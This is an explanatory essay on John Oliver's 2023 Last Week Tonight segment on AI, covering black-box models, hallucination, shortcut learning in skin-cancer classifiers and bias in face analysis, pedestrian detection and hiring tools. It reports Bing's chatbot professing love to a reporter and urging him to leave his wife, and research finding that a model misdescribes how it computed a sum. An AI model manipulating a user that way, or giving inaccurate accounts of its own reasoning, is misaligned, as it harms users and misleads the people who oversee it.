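# John Oliver's 2023 Last Week Tonight segment on artificial intelligence

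## What the segment was and how it explained AI

*Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* is a satirical news programme that the British comedian John Oliver has presented on the American cable channel HBO since April 2014. On 26 February 2023, in the second episode of the tenth season, Oliver devoted the main story, the long researched item that fills most of an episode, to artificial intelligence. The San Francisco company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT three months earlier. Oliver granted that AI could do a lot of good, set aside talk of an "AI apocalypse", and argued that the pressing problems were in systems already in use. He said that nobody could fully explain their outputs, that they gave wrong answers in a very confident tone, and that they learned prejudice from their data.

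The main story runs for 28 minutes on YouTube, and TheTVDB's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the full episode at 39 minutes. About 520,000 people in the United States watched the first broadcast, narrowly the largest audience of the season's 21 episodes. Fortune (2023) noted a month later that the first-night audience for an HBO show is usually only a fraction of the eventual one, and *Last Week Tonight* also posts its main stories on YouTube for free. *A Decade of The Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* (Pipaleshwar, 2025) puts the average video on the channel at 2 to 6 million views. If the AI story drew an average number of views there, they outnumbered the first-night audience by at least roughly four to one, though some of those views came from people who watched more than once.

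### How a main story works

The programme's first main story, on the 2014 Indian election, lasted about ten minutes, but by 2023 a main story could fill most of half an hour, without advertisements. Oliver plays a clip from a news report, explains what it means, and makes a joke before the audience tires of the explanation. Fresh Air's radio review *Now in its 10th season* (2023), from the week before the AI episode, described him as "always counter-punching with a punchline" when things get too serious.

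Oliver makes part of his argument through jokes. After a clip of a program mastering the Atari game Breakout, he says that of course it got good, because it did nothing else, and compares it to thirteen-year-olds who play Fortnite. The comparison is a decent account of what makes an AI system "narrow".

Fortune (2015) observed that Oliver often ends with a call to action, and Pipaleshwar lists several, from a petition on net neutrality to a sale of stamps that raised money for the US Postal Service. In the AI story, unusually, he left the remedy to lawmakers and companies and gave viewers nothing to sign or buy.

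Viewers seem to watch Oliver for information. Pipaleshwar sorted 2,403 YouTube comments on a *New York Times* interview with Oliver by keyword, and words about information appeared roughly twice as often as words about humour. People who comment under a long interview with Oliver are mostly fans, so the result can't be generalised to his whole audience. Still, it is a reason to hold the segment's explanations to the standard of a documentary.

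The clips also call for some caution. The segment opens with a humanoid robot that plays a patient for trainee therapists and, after complaining about the bus, comes out as gay. In MetaFilter's *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver* (2023), a commenter called jeremias said that the therapist in the clip was his wife and that he had watched the filming. He said it was a marketing video for a Swedish robotics company, and that the director dropped the planned theme of bullying on the day and improvised. If he is right, much of the oddness came from the director rather than the AI.

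### The moment, and two earlier items

AI was a timely subject when the segment aired. By one estimate, ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, making it the fastest-growing consumer app in history. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and announced an AI-powered version of its search engine, Bing. Google was about to launch a rival chatbot, Bard. Television reporters were routinely reading copy aloud and then revealing that ChatGPT had written it.

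The programme had covered related subjects before. In early March 2019 it ran a main story on automation, in which Oliver coaxed children into saying that they wanted to grow up to do "non-routine tasks" calling for social intelligence and creative problem-solving. Common Dreams' *What John Oliver Gets Wrong About Robots and Jobs* (2019) welcomed the story's nuance but called its narratives "obsolete". In August 2022 the programme ran a lighter item on AI image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Chortle's *John Oliver on AI images* (2022) reported that users typed in Oliver's name more than any other late-night host's and liked to link him with cabbages. Oliver responded by marrying a real cabbage, with the actor Steve Buscemi officiating.

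### The segment in order

After the therapy robot, Oliver covers ChatGPT's popularity, an AI-written Eminem rap about cats, investment in AI, student cheating, and a reporter's unnerving conversation with the Bing chatbot. Just before the seven-minute mark, he sets aside talk of an apocalypse and starts to explain the technology. He notes that AI is already used in phones, televisions and the software that ranks job applications. He then distinguishes narrow from general AI, describes deep learning, and shows the Breakout clip at ten minutes. Next he discusses benefits for medicine and protein research, followed by worries about jobs and artists' pictures.

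Oliver doesn't reach the "key problems baked into the way AI works" until about fifteen minutes in, past the halfway point. He begins with the black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings nobody can explain, and likens it to a factory for Slim Jim meat snacks. His examples are the Bing chatbot again, a chatbot's biography of an imaginary Belgian chemist, a skin-cancer detector that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. On bias, he covers the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's work on data sets full of light-skinned men, then hiring tools, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, and ChatGPT's clumsy filters. He concludes that the problem with AI is not that it is smart but that it is "stupid, in ways we can't always predict". He then asks for explainable AI, meaning systems whose individual answers people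 can trace to reasons, and points to the rules that the European Union was drafting. He calls AI a mirror of its makers and ends with a knock-knock joke by ChatGPT.

Scraps from the Loft's *Artificial Intelligence* and km4s.ca's *The AI explainer you didn't know you wanted, but you need* (2023) are unofficial transcripts of the segment. The km4s.ca version omits many of the jokes. The two match on nearly everything except names, such as Buolamwini, which one spells "Blome-Wini" and the other "bloom weenie".

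### Narrow AI, general AI and deep learning

Oliver defined narrow AI as a system that can do "only one narrowly defined task, or small set of related tasks". He defined general AI as "systems that demonstrate intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks", and gave examples from films, J.A.R.V.I.S. in *Iron Man* and the operating system in *Her*. He classed all AI then in use as narrow, which was already debatable for a chatbot that wrote essays, news copy and rap lyrics. He said some scientists thought general AI was at least a decade away, while others doubted it would ever arrive.

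He used the distinction to reassure people about the Bing chatbot, which had produced the sentence "I want to be alive". He said it was just generating text and was not self-aware, "yet". But he had defined general AI by the range of tasks a system can do, not by awareness, so a system could be very general and feel nothing. His reassurance may well be correct, but it doesn't follow from his definitions.

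Oliver said narrow AI had become so good because of deep learning. People have to teach traditional programs how to do a task, he said, whereas deep learning programs get "minimal instruction, massive amounts of data" and then, essentially, teach themselves. These programs use neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple calculations, with adjustable numbers that set how strongly one calculation affects the next. During training, the network produces an output, and the training procedure measures how far off it was and adjusts the numbers so that the next attempt is slightly better. After enough rounds, the adjusted numbers let the network do the task without anyone having written rules for it.

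In the Breakout clip, a program learns to play a game in which the player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. According to the clip, the program was given only the goal of winning. After 100 games it had learned to hit the ball, and after 300 it did so better than a person. After 500 it had learned to dig a tunnel up one side of the wall and send the ball through, so that it bounced around above the bricks and broke many of them at once. Oliver didn't name the laboratory, which was DeepMind. London Review of Books' *Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins* credits the same company with the protein work that Oliver praised a minute later.

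The program did "teach itself" in the sense that nobody showed it the tunnel. But DeepMind's engineers gave it the picture on the screen, the moves it could make and the running score, which they chose as the measure of success. They also designed the network and the method for adjusting it. The program began with more or less random moves. When a move led to points, the training procedure raised the network's rating of that move in similar situations. The program came to favor the tunnel because a ball trapped above the wall keeps scoring with little risk that the bat will miss it.

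Breakout is also an odd illustration for this segment. The program learned from its own play rather than from human data, so it had no human prejudice to absorb. The systems that worry Oliver in the second half learn from people's records, and people do more of the teaching than his phrase "teaches itself" suggests. In his Parkinson's example, researchers fed an algorithm thousands of voice recordings from people with and without the disease, so somebody first had to know who was ill. ChatGPT learned to predict text that people had written, and then OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the program's attempts. A viewer who takes Oliver's phrase literally will find it harder to see how bias enters these systems.

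Oliver was fairly generous about AI's benefits. He said that researchers were training AI to detect some conditions earlier and more accurately than doctors can, but the Parkinson's clip shows only that the algorithm learned to tell the two groups of voices apart. It gives no error rate or comparison with a doctor. The protein example is stronger. A protein's shape matters for understanding diseases and designing drugs but is slow to work out by experiment, and by 2022 DeepMind had shared the structures of 200 million proteins, as the London Review of Books reports.

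### Jobs, schoolwork and artists' pictures

Oliver said that AI might hit white-collar work this time, including data processing, writing and even programming. He repeated a point from the programme's earlier coverage, that automation threatens some jobs but changes others and creates new ones. An expert in one clip listed the jobs that would be "affected", a word he preferred to "replaced", putting lawyers first, followed by copywriters and screenwriters. He thought lawyers who work with AI would replace lawyers who don't.

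That is less comforting than it sounds, because if each lawyer gets more work done with AI, the profession may need fewer of them. The clip doesn't mention this. The reassurance also fits poorly with the 2019 automation story, in which children were supposed to fall back on creative problem-solving. Four years later, programs were writing copy and making pictures, but Oliver kept the old conclusion without asking whether the reasons for it still applied.

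The segment's material on schoolwork is mostly anecdotal. Students had ChatGPT write essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and 5% of those who answered an informal poll at Stanford said they had handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, though a figure from an informal poll about cheating could be too high or too low. Officials at Vanderbilt University also had to apologise for using ChatGPT to write a consoling email after the mass shooting at Michigan State University.

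Oliver had a stronger case about artists. Companies had trained image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, without permission, on billions of pictures from the internet, including artists' work. One artist searched a database used to train some of these programs and found private medical photographs that her doctor had taken. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told an interviewer that he didn't really want to be involved in the question of plagiarism, then conceded that he might be. Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, had already sued Midjourney and two other companies.

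The photo agency Getty Images was suing too, and Oliver thought it "might have a case", because Stable Diffusion had produced a picture with a warped Getty logo on it. The program generates new images, and the logo appears because so many of the pictures it was trained on had one. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reprinted the picture and joked that the company had forgotten to take the logo out, which isn't quite how it happens. The logo is good evidence of what was in the training data but weaker evidence of direct copying. Getty's London case mostly failed. Getty dropped its central claim, about training, during the trial, and in November 2025 the High Court found for it only on a narrow trademark point about images bearing its watermark.

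### Reception in 2023

The press liked the segment, though much of the coverage just retold the jokes. SFist said that Oliver "rightfully skewers" products that weren't ready for the public. The engineering site Design News, in *John Oliver Nails It on AI*, said that for a non-technical programme the team "got artificial intelligence right, even the scary parts". km4s.ca, a site for people who work with newcomers to Canada, recommended the segment as a fantastic introduction. On 1 March the MIT Media Lab (2023), Buolamwini's former laboratory, posted a short notice that the episode had highlighted her work on bias, but did not assess the rest of the segment.

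The most substantial criticism came from Analytics India Magazine's *John Oliver's AI Rant Continues*. It agreed that Oliver's concerns about jobs and art were valid, but held that his account of the black box "isn't entirely true", because researchers can work out which features of an input sway a network's answer and infer from those what goes on inside. This is a fair qualification and not much of a refutation. Oliver had said that such programs *can* leave even their engineers unable to explain a result, and an inference from outside may still leave them there. The magazine also faulted Oliver for marvelling at AI without mentioning that it couldn't plan, a point it took from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That objection has dated badly, since AI agents now plan and finish long software tasks, and planning had little to do with hearing Parkinson's in a voice anyway. (The same article credits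 Midjourney to the wrong company.)

A YouTube commenter raised a sharper objection to Last Week Tonight's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Oliver wanted companies to open their black boxes, but the commenter replied that developers don't know how their AI systems work either. The commenter compared this to pouring water through a box of sand, where anyone can watch the water trickle down without knowing why it took the path it did.

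## The black box: errors that makers cannot explain

The YouTube commenter with the box of sand identified a real confusion in the segment. According to Oliver, the black box problem arises when a program does something "complex beyond human comprehension, teaches itself, and doesn't show its work", so even its engineers can't explain how it reached a result. He then compares AI to a Slim Jim factory, where we know what goes in ("barnyard anuses and hot glue") and what comes out, but what happens in between is "a bit of a mystery".

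The company that makes Slim Jims knows what happens in its factory, though. Customers don't know only because nobody has shown them, and an inspector could find out in an afternoon. Oliver's joke is therefore about a trade secret, not something nobody knows, as in his definition. He mixes the two again near the end. In the transcript at Scraps from the Loft, he says we should understand "exactly how and why an AI came up with its answers", then says that companies will be reluctant to open up their programs and we may need to force them. Forcing them would get us only what they know, which may not include how and why the AI came up with its answers.

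### Secrecy and inscrutability

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had already distinguished three reasons algorithms are hard to understand in her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Companies keep some algorithms secret to protect their business. Most people can't read code, so they couldn't follow an algorithm even if they had it. And even experts with full access to a machine learning system can fail to understand it, because its solutions don't break down into steps a person would take. One of her examples is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might recognise an 8 by its two loops, but the network has no step for finding loops. It uses a large set of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and printing them all out does little to explain how it recognises a digit.

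A disclosure law would deal with the secrecy, but it would not make the weights any easier to understand. Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral have all published the weights of large language models for anyone to download, and people still cannot find the reason for an answer simply by reading them.

Disclosure still helps indirectly. Outsiders with access to a model can run their own tests on it, and those with access to its training data can look for patterns that might have caused its errors. So Oliver may have been right to want companies to disclose more, even though that wouldn't give him the explanations he asked for.

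### Bing's declaration of love

In February 2023 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose asked Microsoft why, and the company didn't know. Oliver found this troubling and compared it to Microsoft not being able to explain obscene behaviour by Clippy, the old cartoon assistant in Word.

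Secrecy was part of the trouble with Bing. In an NPR story carried by WFAE (2023), the reporter Bobby Allyn attributed the companies' secrecy partly to an "arms race" among the big technology firms. When Oliver's segment aired, Microsoft hadn't said which OpenAI model Bing was using. Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that the model was GPT-4, but OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and the details of its training data, citing competition and safety.

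In Roose's column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said he didn't know why Bing had declared its love. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, since most people's chats with Bing were shorter and more focused. The segment leaves out this partial explanation. Scott said Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversations, and within days it had capped them at five turns, acting on a rough idea of the cause without being able to explain the particular answer.

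Roose said the declaration came "out of nowhere", which somewhat understates his own part in it. Fortune (2023) reported that he had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that people repress, and that its replies had already included a wish to be human and a secret name, Sydney. A program that continues text plausibly might well follow talk of hidden longings with a confession of love. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the program kept returning to the subject.

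Roose also asked the chatbot why it had declared its love for him. It replied that he was the first person to listen to it and the best person it had ever met. Oliver's joke explanation, that Roose was employed and "listened", is similar. The program generated these apparent reasons in the same way as it generated the declaration, so they need explaining too.

In defence of the release, Scott said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", and another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, told NPR much the same. If they were right, the company was relying on the public to find out what its product would do. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought Microsoft should have kept the chatbot in the lab a little longer.

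### The chemist who never existed

In Oliver's next example, a reporter (from the New York Times, according to the Guardian's recap of the segment) asked a chatbot for an essay on the "Belgian chemist and political philosopher Antoine De Machelet", who never existed. The chatbot produced a cogent, well-organised biography full of imaginary facts. Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model presents false content as fact. Oliver called these programs "the George Santos of technology", after the congressman who had invented much of his own CV.

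The joke is right about the chatbot's confidence, but "incredibly dishonest" fits less well, because Santos knew where he had and hadn't worked. The chatbot was given a request that treated De Machelet as real, and the most likely text to follow a request for a biography is a biography. The basic training procedure doesn't check whether the person exists. Readers can't easily tell the true from the false because much of what ChatGPT wrote was accurate, as Kahn (2022) pointed out in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?* soon after the chatbot's release.

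The best general account of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025 by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It argues that a model can learn spelling from examples because spelling mostly follows rules, but can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen because birthdays follow none. The paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that it answers and its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. The facts that appear once matter because they give a good estimate of how many facts the model has missed altogether.

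That explains why models make errors, but not why they guess instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by declining to answer, so it scores better if it always guesses.

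They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 50% sure would score 0.5 − (0.5 × 3) = −1 on average by guessing, so it should decline, while one that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 and should answer.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older model first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

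Researchers understand fairly well why hallucinations happen in general, but they would struggle to say why the chatbot gave De Machelet that particular career. The chatbot's answer depended on billions of weights, each adjusted during training by a vast number of documents. Chatbots also usually choose words partly at random, so repeating the request might have produced a different career.

Oliver said that tracing an error often means examining "the exact information and parameters it was fed". People feed in the information, but the parameters are the weights, which training produces. In this case, a search of the training data presumably wouldn't turn up De Machelet.

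### "Rulers are malignant"

The researchers did work out what had gone wrong with the skin-cancer detector, which came from Stanford University. According to Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer*, the team took a Google network that could already sort everyday pictures into 1,000 categories and trained it further on nearly 130,000 images of skin disease. It then matched the performance of 21 dermatologists on more than 370 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

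Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, described the problem in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*. The algorithm was "more likely to call it cancer" when a picture included a ruler, because pictures with rulers in the data set more often showed cancer. He explained to The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to get out a ruler only when a lesion worries them. The network relied on a feature that was correlated with cancer in its training data but did not cause it, which researchers call shortcut learning.

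Oliver's punchline comes almost word for word from Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a commentary by members of the Stanford team. They wrote that the algorithm "inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant". The segment simplifies the rest in a few ways:

- Oliver said that the images showed "diseased and healthy skin". They showed skin diseases, over 2,000 of them, and the hard part was telling cancers from harmless lesions.
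- He said the program was "way more likely" to classify an image with a ruler as cancerous. The commentary says it "appeared more likely", and gives no figure in the passage about rulers.
- He didn't mention that the program had matched the dermatologists, so a viewer would probably conclude that it didn't work.

Others have exaggerated the story further. Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, a post on the blog Weird Universe, quotes a version in which the ruler influenced the model more than anything else, then traces the story back to the Stanford commentary, which makes a much milder claim. Computer scientists had long told a similar story, probably a legend, about an army network that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of spotting tanks. The ruler story, by contrast, comes from named researchers describing their own program.

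The program's match with the dermatologists also deserves some caution. Some of the test images came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and ruler markings are more common in the pictures of cancer in its public archive. If the test images had the same pattern, the shortcut would have raised the program's score, and the test wouldn't have exposed it. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) describes a more recent study in which a modern model matched doctors with three to ten years' experience, but dermatologists with more than ten years beat every AI system.

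Oliver used the ruler error to illustrate the black box problem, but it's an odd example because Novoa could explain it in two sentences. Investigators explained the Uber crash too. The worrying part is that the program looked excellent before anyone noticed the error.

### What a coloured sticker can do

Novoa's team didn't quantify the ruler effect, but Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured a very similar one in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They used the ISIC archive, where some photographs include a coloured patch used as a colour chart. Patches appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so a network trained on these images could learn to treat a patch as a sign that there is no cancer.

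The researchers trained a standard network on 80% of the images and then altered some of the rest. First they painted skin over the patches in benign images. The network had classified nearly all of these images correctly before the change, but afterward it classified 21.1% of them as malignant. It had relied on the patches, but it could still classify most of the images correctly without them.

Then they took 361 malignant test images and pasted a patch into each, away from the lesion. The diagnosis flipped to benign in 69.5% of them, or about 251 images. Before the change, the network had caught 88.6% of these cancers, and afterwards it caught 19.1%. (The paper describes the 69.5% as a share of the cancers that the network had first diagnosed correctly. The other figures only fit if it is a share of all 361, and in that case the patches hid about 78% of the cancers it had caught.)

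To fix this, Nauta and colleagues painted out the patches in the training images and retrained the network. It did about as well as before on ordinary test images, and removing patches from benign images now changed only 0.6% of the diagnoses. But pasting patches into malignant images still changed 33.5%. To check whether the patches were hiding something important, the researchers painted skin over the same spots, and the large drops mostly went away. So the patches themselves were still misleading the network. The researchers suspect this was because its training images no longer contained any, but they didn't establish it.

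These figures come from a laboratory experiment and do not measure how often a clinic would miss cancers. The experiment does show that researchers can find and measure a shortcut without fully explaining the network. They changed one thing in the picture, ran it through again and compared the answers, a method that would work even on a program whose insides they had never seen. But they already had to suspect the patches. The method also needs a feature that a computer can cleanly cut out of a picture, which is easier with a sticker than with lighting.

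### How much explanation is enough?

Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) describes a way to look for flaws in a classifier without first suspecting a particular one. Researchers took five skin-cancer classifiers and trained a second AI system to alter pictures until each classifier rated them more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then examined what had changed. They often found features they would look for themselves, such as irregular dark pigment, but sometimes found dubious ones, such as the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. This modest form of explainable AI gives a doctor reasons to check, though it doesn't account for every calculation.

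For some purposes, we may not need even that much. Conger (2024), in *AI improves accuracy of skin cancer diagnoses in Stanford Medicine-led study*, reports on a review of 12 studies in which practitioners caught about 75% of skin cancers on their own and 81.1% with AI help. With that help, they also correctly cleared more of the people who didn't have cancer. A patient might reasonably choose the more accurate diagnosis without waiting for an explanation. But the ruler and the patches suggest that accuracy on one set of pictures may not carry over to another.

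Language models are much harder to explain than skin classifiers, but researchers have made some progress. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examines something close to the De Machelet case. They identified patterns of activity inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how these patterns affect one another as the model produces an answer.

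By default, the model tends to decline questions about people. When a name is familiar, another pattern suppresses the refusal. The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin played, using an unfamiliar name, and the model declined to answer. When they artificially switched on the pattern for familiar names, it answered that he played chess. This suggests that some hallucinations happen when a name is familiar enough to block the refusal but the model has little other information about the person. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't show why the answer was chess.

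The same paper gives a good reason not to trust a chatbot's account of itself. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Internally, it had used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. If a model can't report how it did a sum, there is little reason to trust Bing's stated reasons for loving Roose.

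The authors reported that their methods gave them a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they were studying a simplified copy of the model, which left some of its activity unexplained. The same month, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate ideas, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Their team made the tool a lower priority.

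On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team was shifting its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for monitors on models in use, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

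Nearly four years after the segment, some of the people who have tried hardest to explain "exactly how and why" a language model answers no longer have that as their main goal. A law written to match Oliver's words literally would rule out every large language model now in use, as well as the Stanford classifier. A more modest law could require companies to let outsiders examine the training data and test the system with altered inputs, which would have given someone a fair chance of noticing the rulers.

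## Bias learned from data, and the rules Oliver asked for

Five years before the segment, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini ran outside tests of this kind on face-analysis programs whose makers disclosed very little about them. Oliver used her work to introduce algorithmic bias, in which an automated system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people. He attributed it to "biased inputs leading to biased outputs".

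That fits most of his examples, but the data is flawed in different ways. Some groups hardly appear in it, which was Buolamwini's complaint. Hiring tools can learn from prejudiced decisions. Filters meant to remove offensive text can also remove harmless text by and about minorities. These flaws need different remedies. Adding more dark-skinned faces to a data set may well help a face-analysis program, but a hiring tool trained on prejudiced decisions won't improve if it is given more of them.

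### "Pale male data"

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them a wide range of skin tones and plenty of women. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each person on a six-point scale. The programs made these errors:

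| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two possible answers would give an error rate of 50%, so about 35% is very bad. The programs' overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, hid this. Skin tone alone doesn't explain the errors, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments caused the errors. They found much the same pattern when they looked only at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin tones varied.

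The explanation in Oliver's clip is "pale male data", Buolamwini's name for data sets full of light-skinned men. She and Gebru had found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one public collection of faces and 86.2% of another. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't establish it, because researchers used those collections to test programs, and the three companies didn't say what they had trained theirs on.

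The companies improved their programs anyway. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test, which did not require seeing inside the programs. It found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM.

### Which pedestrians does a car miss?

According to the same clip, pedestrian tracking for self-driving cars was less accurate on darker-skinned people. The clip doesn't identify who found this. The Guardian's recap, which Scraps from the Loft reprints, credits Buolamwini, but the finding probably comes from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019).

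The researchers ran eight standard image-recognition models on street scenes from New York and the San Francisco area, but didn't test a self-driving car. Each model draws a box around every person it detects, and the researchers compared it with the correct box by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. They then scored the models on average precision, which rises when a model finds more people and falls when it raises false alarms. When a detection needed a ratio of at least 0.75 to count, the models' average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. With a looser threshold of 0.5, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

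So the models detected both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. An inexact box might matter if a car uses it to judge where someone is, but the model has still detected the person. The sample was also small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers estimated that a single model's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap. They thought the gap was probably real because it kept appearing across models and training settings.

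Six months after the segment, King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) seemed to confirm the finding. It reported that eight detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. But the later version of the underlying paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), no longer has that gap. On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people. Three of the eight showed a statistically significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

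Li and colleagues' result is more consistent with the 2019 study than it first appears. They used the looser rule, under which Wilson and colleagues had also found hardly any difference. Neither study supports the clip's unqualified statement very well.

The large gap was by age. The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, probably in part because children take up less of the picture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually looks from a car.

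A car could also detect a pedestrian and still not stop. Some researchers now use language models to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models treat pedestrians alike. They wrote descriptions of real street scenes and changed only the details about the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop 92% of the time when the description left out the pedestrian's gender, but only 61% of the time for a woman. It stopped for just 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and Mistral, another small model, stopped slightly more often for women than for men. None of these models was driving a car, and a camera doesn't supply a written description of someone's disability. Still, training on more photographs of women wouldn't obviously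 fix this bias, because it affects the decision to stop rather than the detection of the pedestrian.

### The Uber crash

Oliver turned to skin colour after discussing the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. He said AI programs "don't just seem to have a problem with jaywalkers". The transition wrongly makes the crash sound like another case of biased data.

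Investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", Fortune (2019) reported. This was an omission by Uber's engineers, not a prejudice the program learned. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the human operator to step in.

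The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named that as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", including poor supervision of operators. Oliver did say that the jaywalking problem was "among other issues", but few viewers would have guessed that the main issue was the operator's distraction.

### Hiring tools, Amazon and Jared

Oliver's strongest material on bias is about hiring. He cited a report which found that most hiring programs end up biased "by default", because the past decisions they learn from were racist and sexist. The report was *Help Wanted* (2018), by Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a non-profit in Washington. It argues that bias will arise by default unless someone takes active steps against it, which is a bit more hopeful than Oliver made it sound.

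Suppose a company trains a program on its old job applications to predict whom its managers hired, and the managers often rejected women who were as good as the men they hired. The program will predict those decisions more accurately if it gives women lower scores. The company could delete each applicant's sex from the data, but some applications would still contain the words "women's chess club", and the program would learn to lower their scores for those words. Permitted information that stands in for forbidden information is called a proxy.

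Training is supposed to adjust a program's numbers to match the old decisions, so Oliver's phrase "find workarounds" misleadingly makes programs sound sneaky. Developers can easily miss the bias because a program that faithfully copies prejudiced managers will look very accurate.

The best-known example is Amazon's experimental tool, which Reuters reported in 2018 had been trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. As Oliver said, it penalised the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the tool to treat those terms neutrally but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and eventually abandoned it. Reuters also reported that the tool favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Oliver left this out, but the verbs illustrate a proxy better than the colleges do, since few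 people would think to delete "executed". Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The Jared story is funnier but weaker as evidence, since nobody has named the company involved. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, told Quartz in 2018 about a screening tool that a client was considering. An audit found that the two factors the tool treated as most indicative of job performance were being named Jared and having played high-school lacrosse. The client didn't use the tool.

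Oliver attributed this to biased hiring decisions, but the tool was predicting performance. Perhaps managers were prejudiced and gave better reviews to men from wealthy schools. Or perhaps the data covered few employees, and a couple of the best were called Jared by chance. Employers shouldn't hire on either basis, even though only the first involves prejudice.

### Are people any better?

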